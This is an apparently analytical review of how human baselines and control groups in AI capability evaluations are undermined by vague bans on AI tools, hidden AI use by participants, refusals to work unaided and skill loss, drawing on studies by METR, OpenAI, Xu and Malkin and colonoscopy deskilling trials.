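Even what a ban on "AI tools" covers depends on what people call AI at the time. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that a control group always has some technology, possibly including something that people used to call AI and no longer do, and that the comparison is "always relative to something". The interviewee gave the example of research on how Copilot affects programmers, who had editors that completed their code before Copilot.

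Code completion shows the difficulty. An older editor suggests the names of variables and functions already in a program, while Copilot can write whole passages of code. METR's instructions separate the two by whether the tool does the work. This distinction was easier to apply when the two came in separate products. If an editor includes both, a baseliner has to know which settings to switch off.

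Biology has a similar problem with design software. The sample text by McCaslin and colleagues bans "AI assistance tools" but allows molecular modelling applications, and their standard lists biological design tools among the resources a developer might provide. Many of these tools now rely on machine learning. The sample rule seems to allow them, because a biologist would probably not call them AI assistants, but METR's ban on "any other AI tools" would exclude them if a baseliner took it literally.

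Both rules are unclear about machine translation. It is a form of AI, but people used it for years before chatbots, and a baseliner might well think that "Google does not count" covers Google's translation service. Banning it would disadvantage baseliners who need to read a source in another language. But a baseliner who uses a chatbot to translate a paper can also ask the chatbot to explain it.

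Two honest people can therefore use different tools while following the same rule. Suppose half of a group of novices avoid anything that looks like AI and pass 20 per cent of the tasks, while the other half read AI summaries and pass 30 per cent. The baseline is 25 per cent. Another team, whose novices all read the rule strictly, measures a baseline of 20 per cent. A model that passes 22 per cent of the tasks is worse than novices in the first study and better in the second. Asking participants afterwards whether they used AI may not help, because their answers depend on how they interpret the rule.

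McCaslin and colleagues note that participants may break a study's conditions because nobody explained them clearly. They also mention controls who use AI "after hours", which raises the question of whether a rule also applies between sessions. In Amazon's study, a ban that covered only the sessions would have let the crossover group consult a chatbot overnight.

The practitioners described control groups with basic internet search, with non-AI software, and even with access to human experts. Several of them wanted shared conventions. Researchers would state which technology or way of working the AI replaces, and might adopt standard bundles of tools for common settings, such as academic research. Paskov and colleagues add that the right choice depends on the research question. (Whether the control group should have AI at all is a separate dispute.)

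### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

A clear rule doesn't help readers if the developer doesn't publish it. One practitioner complained that safety reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to address this kind of omission, in consultation with 23 experts. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, and a report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Three criteria apply if a developer uses a human baseline:

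- The developer states how many people took part and what qualifications they had. For full credit, it also explains how it recruited them.
- The developer gives their scores. For full credit, it adds a measure of uncertainty and discloses any important differences between the people's test and the model's.
- The developer states how much time people had and which resources, such as internet access or biological design tools. For full credit, it also describes how it motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems it observed, including failure to follow instructions.

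These criteria are useful, but a developer could meet them without making clear whether participants could use AI. For example, "Participants had eight hours and internet access" seems to satisfy the minimum for the last criterion. The reporting template has a blank for permitted tools but none for prohibited ones. The baseline criteria also don't cover the baseliners' experience with AI.

McCaslin and colleagues justify the criterion on testing conditions mainly by the danger that people who lack time, tools or motivation will set too low a baseline, which overstates a model's risk. Hidden AI use usually raises the baseline and understates the risk, so a developer should explain what it did to prevent both errors.

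The requirement to report problems covers only those the developer noticed. If a report doesn't mention AI use, the developer might have looked for it and found none, or might never have looked. McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has ignored a requirement that applies only in some circumstances. They also stress that STREAM grades the reporting, not the evaluation, so a developer can earn full marks for honestly reporting a poor baseline.

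A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another reference point, such as a more capable model or thresholds set by an expert panel. McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid reasons to involve cost, law, safety, or tasks where a human comparison would be uninformative. They don't list the difficulty of stopping participants from using AI, though a developer could argue that this makes a sound baseline infeasible.

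The 28 criteria do not cover control groups. For trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance, based on interviews with people who had run them. Under this guidance, developers should report what they did to prevent contamination and other breaches, any notable cases, and how these may have affected the results. They should also state which models the assisted group had, whether safeguards were active, and what training and previous experience with AI the participants had.

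### Which of the 33 guidelines apply

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials in much more detail, and three of its 33 guidelines directly concern unsanctioned AI use.

Guideline 25 recommends that researchers specify and justify the control condition, which might be no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice. Guideline 13 recommends keeping objective records of what people used and defining compliance in measurable terms, such as using the assigned AI tool for more than 80 per cent of the tasks. That example suits the assisted group, but the paper gives no equivalent figure for how much AI use puts a control participant in breach. The obvious limit, zero, is hard to apply if ordinary searches return AI text. Guideline 15 is mostly about measuring effort, but it includes a check that the assisted group used AI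 and the control group did not.

Several other guidelines help indirectly:

- Guideline 14 recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled. Researchers who supply the search tool themselves could use this to remove AI answers.
- Guideline 29 recommends testing whether the results hold up when compliance varies.
- Guideline 31 recommends defining violations in advance, with examples, and deciding beforehand which ones lead to exclusion.
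- Guideline 32 recommends tracking exposure to the treatment during the study, with thresholds that trigger a review or a pause.
- Guideline 33 recommends recording people's previous use of AI before randomisation.

None of the 33 covers AI text in search results. The paper also defines contamination narrowly, as control participants gaining access to "the treatment". Read strictly, this excludes a control participant's use of a rival company's chatbot. If control participants turn to public AI tools after a new release in the middle of a study, the paper classes this as an outside event, not contamination. Paskov and colleagues include "comparable systems" in their definition, which covers the rival's chatbot. Under the narrower definition, a trial could report no contamination even if half of its control group used ChatGPT.

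The guidelines are also untested. According to the paper, nobody has yet checked whether studies that follow them turn out better.

Guideline 31 probably helps most with the ambiguous cases, because giving examples forces researchers to decide them before the study. A rule with such examples might name the permitted search engines and require participants to turn off AI answers. It might allow machine translation but not translation by a chatbot, and let a code editor complete existing names but not write new lines. It could list the permitted modelling software by name and version, and apply from the first briefing to the final submission, including evenings. Such a rule would not keep out AI-written web pages. Researchers can block the worst sites, but they will probably have to accept that the control group sees some AI text, and say so in the report.

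## How often do people use AI anyway, and can it be detected?

Participants can break even a carefully worded rule on AI use. Most measurements of hidden AI use come from online platforms that pay people small sums for short tasks. The three trials below are closer to dangerous-capability testing, but only one has a published breach rate, and that rate is based on what participants admitted.

### Paid participants online

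*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) gave an early estimate of how many crowd workers use AI. About half a year after ChatGPT came out, Veselovsky and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise the abstracts of medical papers, which a chatbot can do in seconds. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from synthetic ones and ran it on the workers' submissions. According to Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Veselovsky's team estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers used a language model.

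A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), tried a similar task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. The classifier judged 33 per cent of the summaries more likely synthetic than not, with a 95 per cent interval of 26 to 40. A raw count like this includes false alarms and omits AI text that the classifier missed. The usual correction is

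true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate),

and adjusting for both errors in this way gave 35 per cent.

The follow-up also logged copying and pasting, which gives a rough check on the classifier. About 53 per cent of the workers copied and pasted. The classifier flagged 55 per cent of their summaries and 9 per cent of everyone else's. The 9 per cent is the classifier's false-positive rate for people who didn't copy if they all wrote their own summaries, and an overestimate if a few of them retyped a chatbot's answer.

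In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid 250 people in the United States to answer a survey about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes, copying, pasting and switches between browser tabs, and told participants so. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted it at the end. These criteria flagged 8 per cent of the people who took the basic five-minute survey on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of those who took it on Mechanical Turk, although the entry requirements were the same.

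Nobody had told these participants not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific to avoid it, they found no sign of AI use. That is encouraging, but the 8 per cent was four people out of 50, and the difference between four and none could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.12). The 95 per cent interval around the 8 per cent runs from about 3 to 19 per cent.

Xu and Malkin had no independent way to verify who had used AI. Their method can wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor, and it misses people who retype a chatbot's answer. They also count only AI help with writing the open answers, so asking a chatbot to explain a question doesn't count. That is reasonable for an opinion survey, but in a test of scientific skill, the explanation could be the chatbot's most valuable help.

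The tasks and detection methods changed between 2023, when the figure on Prolific was 33 per cent, and 2025, when it was 8 per cent, so the fall is not good evidence that people have become more honest. Other estimates that Xu and Malkin collect are also hard to compare. In one survey, 34 per cent of participants said they had used AI, while another study found up to 45 per cent copying or pasting text, which is at best an upper limit on AI use.

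### Do experts behave like crowd workers?

Screened experts paid by the hour probably cheat less than these workers. Xu and Malkin paid a flat $1.25 for the short survey, so a worker who finished in half the time doubled her hourly pay. An expert paid by the hour earns no more by finishing early. Experts also usually work under their own names and may want another contract.

But people may not use AI mainly to save time. Suspected AI users in the survey took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though this difference could be due to chance. Some people may use AI to save effort, and an expert paid by the hour could do the same, or could use it to avoid an embarrassing score. A chatbot is also more useful for a hard security problem than for a question about one's own opinion of drones.

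The gap between the two platforms is a further reason for caution. If the same survey can produce 8 per cent in one pool and 84 per cent in another, neither figure is a safe guess for a third pool. I would expect

 screened experts to cheat much less than Mechanical Turk workers, but whether they cheat less than people on Prolific is an open question, and none of these studies tested it.

### Trials closer to dangerous-capability testing

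A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, especially in control groups with internet access. Most control participants carry a phone that can reach a chatbot as good, or nearly as good, as the one being tested.

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had more precautions against unauthorized AI use than the other two trials described here. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that model parts of a process relevant to biological misuse. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

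Both groups worked on laptops and phones the study supplied. For the controls, firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all the AI tools the team knew of, including the AI summaries in search results, which METR's rule did not ban. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and the team blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask friends for help. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and software logged which programs and websites they used.

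Outside the sessions, the only safeguard was a rule that forbade the controls to use AI for the study and forbade both groups to study the topics at home. The sessions covered at most 156 of the roughly 1,400 hours between the first day and the last. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls (5 per cent) said they had occasionally used AI for help with the study, in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

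The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people in the AI group achieved (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 controls (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant. The team had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With only nine successes in total, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

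Known cheating cannot explain much of this. If the true effect were a doubling and all four controls known to have cheated had received the full benefit of AI, the measured ratio would still have been 1.9. For a doubling to be measured as 1.4, about 31 of the 76 controls would have needed that benefit. The small number of successes is a much bigger reason to doubt the main result than the reported breaches.

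Two features of the trial may have made cheating more tempting. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the random assignment, so the controls learned to use a tool that the team then denied them. The controls also became more convinced over the eight weeks that AI would have helped them. (The people who had AI became less convinced that it did.)

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an earlier and much shorter trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

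The controls were told that any use of generative AI, including AI built into search engines, would disqualify them. All participants worked in live, supervised sessions of up to five hours. The experts also had to work at a secure site, where OpenAI confiscated their phones and had a proctor watch their screens. OpenAI took these extra precautions partly because some of the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The experts were therefore watched more closely than the students, even though very few experts used language models every day outside the study and around half of the students did. OpenAI did not report how often controls broke the rule or whether it disqualified anyone.

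*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that compared five people who had ChatGPT and the internet with five who had only non-AI internet resources. The researchers kept participants apart and observed them directly, but they did not describe how they blocked AI or publish a breach rate. The task took about three days, so participants presumably went home in between, and a single control participant who asked a chatbot in the evening would be a fifth of that group.

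| Study and group | Rule against AI | How researchers looked for AI use | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, 49 people on Mechanical Turk | None | Paste logs and self-report | 84% |
| Xu and Malkin, 50 people on Prolific | None | Paste logs and self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, 50 people on Prolific | Request not to use AI | Paste logs and self-report | 0% |
| Hong and colleagues, 76 controls | Ban, with blocking during sessions | Exit survey, with usage logs during sessions | 5%, from the survey |
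| OpenAI, 50 controls | Ban, with disqualification | Live supervision, with screens watched for experts | Not published |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 5 controls | Non-AI resources only | Direct observation | Not published |

### Supervision, laptops and blocked sites

Supervision works best when participants can finish a task in one sitting. OpenAI's participants needed about three hours, so a proctor could watch the whole session. But the threats that worry evaluators take weeks, and during a proxy task that long, participants would have their phones on unsupervised evenings and weekends. In-person supervision also limits recruitment to people who can travel to the site, which is a serious restriction if the study needs rare specialists.

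Separate rooms stop the groups from copying each other during sessions, but participants can still meet elsewhere. Hong and colleagues recruited around Boston, partly through local universities, so some participants may have known one another. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested staggering schedules and recruiting from dispersed places. Both measures make a trial slower or more expensive.

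Restricted laptops and network blocks prevent casual AI use, such as opening a chatbot out of habit, but only on devices and networks the researchers control. Hong and colleagues supplied phones as well as laptops, but their account of the methods doesn't mention collecting participants' own phones. A block list also covers only the AI tools the team knows about, and developers keep adding AI to ordinary websites, so someone has to update the list during the study. Blocking too much would take away resources the control group should have.

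### Recording what people do

Screen recordings and usage logs can reveal a breach after the fact, if someone checks them. At the average attendance in Hong's trial, the controls alone would have produced more than 11,000 hours of recordings, and a recording of a laptop's screen doesn't show a phone next to it. Searching logs with software for the addresses of known chatbots takes much less work, but it finds only the chatbots on its list.

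Paste logs were the most useful evidence in Xu and Malkin's surveys, but they needed careful rules. Nearly a third of the participants copied or pasted something at least once, so a single paste means little. Counting switches between browser tabs was less useful. It agreed with the other evidence for 79.9 per cent of people, but assuming that nobody used AI would have agreed for about 77 per cent. Mouse clicks didn't distinguish AI users from the others at all.

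People can also get round the logging. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 people on Mechanical Turk, and 14 per cent of the responses arrived without keystroke data, which suggests that those participants had altered or switched off the survey's tracking code. The researchers estimated that at least 27.5 per cent may still have used AI. In addition, 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. People who have stopped trying produce a baseline that is too low, so preventing cheating can replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

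Judging the answers themselves is less reliable. Two human raters suspected AI use in 18 per cent of the responses in the main surveys, and the logs or the participants' own admissions supported 80 per cent of those suspicions. Xu and Malkin think the raters did this well mainly because participants didn't try to disguise AI text. A trick question, which asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, also helped. Scientists were named by 16 of the 46 suspected AI users and by one person among the rest. Such a question stops working once participants know about it, and it only catches people who hand the whole survey to a chatbot.

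When few people cheat, a text classifier can flag more innocent people than cheats. Suppose 4 of 76 controls use AI, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of AI text but wrongly flags 9 per cent of honest text. It would flag about ten people, more than six of them innocent. If it checked a notebook entry from each of 39 sessions and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 97 per cent of honest controls at least once. The 9 per cent comes from the Prolific summaries, where it was an upper limit for people who hadn't copied text. The rate for laboratory notes could be quite different.

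Xu and Malkin describe general-purpose detectors as unreliable even on longer texts, but give no false-positive rates for them. To use one, an evaluator would have to measure its errors on the same kind of writing by people known to have worked without AI. Many capability tests produce little text for a detector to classify. In Hong's trial, staff measured laboratory samples, and the answer to a hacking puzzle is the same short string whoever finds it.

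### Pledges, pay and amnesties

An honesty pledge is easy to add. Xu and Malkin cite pre-chatbot research in which taking an oath made people less likely to lie in an experiment, but that research did not test AI use. Their own result for a simple request not to use AI, none of 50 against four of 50, points the same way but is weak evidence. A pledge probably helps most with people who would otherwise have used AI without thinking about it, and probably does little to stop someone who is stuck on a task in the sixth week and has decided to cheat.

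Several of the practitioners interviewed preferred to encourage compliance through pay rather than rely on detection. But evaluators also want participants to try as hard as a real attacker would, and a bonus for good results gives controls a reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues note that contamination may matter less where participants have little reason to perform well, but such participants don't represent a determined attacker well. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. If completing it means staying to the end, the bonus gives participants no extra reason to use AI. Evaluators could also pay a bonus for following the rules, but without some detection it would also go to people who broke them and kept quiet.

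An amnesty lets participants admit breaches after the study without penalty, so that researchers can exclude their data. Xu and Malkin's surveys show that such admissions can miss many breaches. Xu and Malkin asked everyone about AI use and promised that the answer would not affect payment. On Mechanical Turk, the paste logs alone flagged about 39 people in the basic survey, 17 of whom admitted it. On Prolific, the logs flagged five people across three versions of the survey, none of whom admitted it. Some of those flagged may have been innocent, and people who have spent eight weeks with a research team may be more candid than anonymous workers. But if the controls in Hong's trial had admitted AI use at the Mechanical Turk rate, the four who did so would imply about nine users, or 12 per cent of the group.

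## What happens when people will not, or can no longer, work without AI?

The controls who broke the rules in the trials above had agreed to work without AI. Some people now refuse to do so, and others who agree may be out of practice. METR encountered refusals when it tried to repeat a trial of how AI affects software developers' speed.

### METR's first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features. They chose the tasks themselves, and METR asked them to keep each one to two hours or less.

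For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers chose their own tools, mostly Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, but they could still use search engines that rely on AI in the background.

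Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the regression

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε,

where T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. Including F corrects for luck in the coin flips. The AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106, and a simple comparison of average times makes them 34 per cent longer. The regression puts the figure at 19 per cent longer, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

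Reluctance to work without AI seems to have had little effect on this trial. Developers failed to complete seven AI-forbidden tasks and six AI-allowed ones, and screen recordings showed forbidden AI use in only 3 of 54 tasks. Nobody objected during recruitment to working without AI on half the tasks. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that heavy AI users might still have stayed away. One participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again because they didn't want to give up AI on half their tasks.

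The developers' forecasts were wrong on average, but they helped identify which tasks suited AI. AI didn't slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of a third or more. If they had kept those tasks out of the trial, the measured slowdown would have been larger.

### The second trial

METR (2026) started its study again in August 2025 with 57 developers. Ten were among the original 16, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR paid them $50 an hour. During the year, AI agents that can carry out whole programming tasks, such as Claude Code and Codex, had become common among open-source developers.

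With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more), so both intervals include zero. If the change among the returning developers is real, a measurement from early 2025 was out of date within a year, but the ten who came back may differ from the six who didn't.

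METR considers these estimates an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial probably lacks the people who expect the most from AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers METR surveyed also withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

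Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when a coin flip barred them from using AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that turn out to be slow without AI, the remaining ones make unaided work look faster than it is. The regression corrects for this only to the extent that developers foresaw the difficulty.

These problems all make AI look less helpful than it is, so METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. METR also thinks the problems affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. Other problems bias the estimates in a less certain direction. Developers who ran an agent often did unrelated work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, or took on different kinds of task.

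*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog commentary, corrects online posts that presented the second trial as proof of an 18 per cent productivity boost. Its author doubts that anyone can run an effective controlled experiment now that everyone uses AI.

### How much could the missing tasks matter?

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's published data. Across the whole sample, AI cut working time by 6 per cent. The saving was 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5 per cent on the rest. The estimated saving for the developer whom AI helped most was 25 per cent.

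TFD then tried a rough adjustment for selection. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, that the missing tasks resemble the ones with large forecast savings, and that the missing developers resemble the one whom AI helped most. This gives a saving of about 20 per cent. TFD says that the adjustment can't truly correct for the missing data and that its choices deliberately lean towards large effects. For example, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation with thresholds. The analysis gives no measure of uncertainty.

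The adjustment can only use data from tasks that somebody submitted. Finishing a task in 2 hours instead of 20 saves 90 per cent of the time, far more than any of TFD's estimates. But that figure is a developer's own guess, and the developers in the first trial guessed badly.

A survey avoids the problem of refusal because nobody has to give up AI. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more value they create with AI rather than how much time it saves. The two can differ if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. But a survey depends on people's estimates of what they would have done without AI, and the developers in the first trial got that comparison wrong.

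### The effect of the pay cut

METR cut the hourly rate by two thirds between the trials, while AI tools were improving. No group of developers worked at the old rate with the new tools, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much each change contributed to the refusals. From its interviews and surveys, METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the lower pay contributed. The participant who expected to turn down any repeat of the first trial had been offered $150 an hour and still gave the loss of AI as the reason, which supports this view a little.

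Pay and AI can also act together. Suppose a developer values an hour of her time at $120 and plans to do a task anyway, which would take two hours with AI. If she keeps it out of the trial, it costs her $240 of time. If she submits it, she has an even chance of having to do it without AI. At $150 an hour she gains on every hour she works, so she submits everything. At $50 an hour she loses $70 on every hour, and submitting is worthwhile only if the task would take less than

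(120 + 50) / (120 − 50) ≈ 2.4

times as long without AI as with it. She would therefore submit ordinary tasks and withhold the ones where AI helps most. As AI tools improve, more of her tasks cross that line even if the pay stays the same.

A pay cut can produce the same pattern of missing tasks as a growing reliance on AI, so higher pay may fix part of the problem. METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks and running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI either for everything or not at all, but it expects that more developers would then refuse to take part.

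### Who is left to sit an unaided baseline?

Evaluators who test dangerous capabilities usually set the tasks themselves, so baseliners can't withhold tasks as METR's developers did. But baseliners can still decline to take part, or give up on a task they would have finished with AI.

METR's experience doesn't show which way this biases a baseline. The developers missing from its second trial are probably those who *gain* most from AI. In an uplift trial, their absence makes the uplift look too small, which is falsely reassuring. An unaided baseline measures how well people do alone, and someone who gains a lot from AI may be strong or weak without it. If a share q of the people approached refuse, the error in the baseline is

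q × (W − U),

where W is the average unaided score of those who are willing and U is what the refusers would have scored. In the invented example from the start, experts solved 65 of 100 tasks. If 40 per cent of the experts approached had refused and would have averaged 50, the average for all of them would be 59, and the baseline is six tasks too high. If the refusers would have averaged 80, the average for all would be 71, and the baseline is six tasks too low. The evaluator doesn't know U, because those people never took the test.

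Refusals could bias the baseline in either direction. Earlier studies that Becker and colleagues review tend to find that AI helps less experienced workers most. If those workers are the ones who refuse to work without it, the remaining participants are stronger than average, so the baseline is too high and a model looks less capable than it should. But highly skilled people usually have better-paid uses for their time, so a low fee drives them away first. In that case the baseline is too low and the test errs toward a false alarm.

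Evidence from competitive programming fits the first argument. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI reliance in their practice records went with slower growth in skill. The exception was users who appeared on the rosters of two major contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for contests that prohibit AI selects people who used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. Baseliners recruited from contest rosters would probably have kept their unaided skill, but they may not represent programmers in general. These findings are correlations, and Codeforces ratings may themselves reflect hidden AI use.

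Whether the baseline is too high or too low may depend on the fee. If the pay is generous, highly skilled people have little financial reason to refuse, so those who still refuse are mainly people who would struggle or feel uncomfortable without AI. I therefore expect well-paid unaided baselines to be too high, while poorly paid ones could be too high or too low. Evaluators could test this by offering a higher fee to a random subset of recruits and comparing the scores. They could also record how many people declined, their reasons and their qualifications.

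### Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

Even people who agree to work unaided may do worse than they would have done before they used AI. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility for long-term users. If unaided skill declines, a trial could show a speed-up only because people have become slower without AI. Their data can't settle the question. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor was about 25 per cent faster with AI, but a second developer later reported more than 100 hours, and adding that person's tasks brought the estimated speed-up to about zero.

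Skill loss among participants has the opposite effect to hidden AI use. It lowers an unaided baseline, so a model looks stronger by comparison, and it weakens a control group, so uplift looks larger. Both make a false alarm more likely if the people the baseline represents have kept their skill.

The most direct evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, in late 2021 four Polish centres began using AI to detect growths, and afterwards randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The 19 doctors had each performed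 more than 2,000 procedures.

Budzyń and colleagues found that, in colonoscopies done without AI, doctors detected at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the 6-point fall, and an odds ratio of 0.69 for exposure to AI in an analysis that included patients' age and sex. If experts' test scores fell by the same proportion, the experts in the invented example would solve 51 tasks instead of 65, and a model that solved 55 would look better than them instead of worse.

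The figure may not be reliable even for colonoscopy, and applying it to other skills would be rash. The study randomly assigned which procedures used AI, but by then every doctor in it had been exposed to AI. It had no comparison group of doctors who went unexposed over the same months, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions from Science Media Centre Spain. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, holds that before-and-after comparisons of this kind can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it.

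Clinicians may also do worse without AI for reasons other than lost ability. Scientific American quotes the study's explanation that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they make decisions without it. A doctor who is paying less attention might recover quickly, or might do better on a test that gave them a strong reason to concentrate.

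### A trial that found no lasting loss

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a stand-in for the adenoma rate.

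| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn | Odds ratio, after v before (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Between the first phase and the last, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

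The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors runs down to 0.76 and the Polish one runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so a modest decline is consistent with both. The experienced Norwegians also detected no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. In the last phase, some of the less experienced doctors performed few procedures, three of them 25 or fewer, and the mix of patients had changed. Doctors early in their careers also improve with practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

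The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The average gap between the Norwegians' procedures with AI and those in the last phase was about four months for experienced doctors and about six months for the others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once AI is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it, though they caution that natural improvement over three years complicates that result too.

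Baseliners are more like the Polish doctors, because they use AI at work until the day of the test and go back to it afterwards. If the loss of skill is temporary, evaluators could ask them to work without AI for some weeks beforehand. But people who won't give up AI for half their tasks are unlikely to agree to that, and those who do agree may be the ones who have lost the least skill.

### Learning a skill with AI

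Novices, by contrast, may never have learned to do the work without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers, who had used Python at least weekly for a year, did two coding tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned.

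Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent (p = 0.01), a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Reports that the AI group scored "17% lower" refer to percentage points; the drop was about a quarter of the other group's score. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

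Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose how to use it, so those who already understood more may have asked better questions. With 26 people in each group, each pattern of use also covers only a few people. The quiz shows that people learned less in one sitting, not that they lost a skill they had. Because it came straight after the tasks, it can't show whether they would have caught up.

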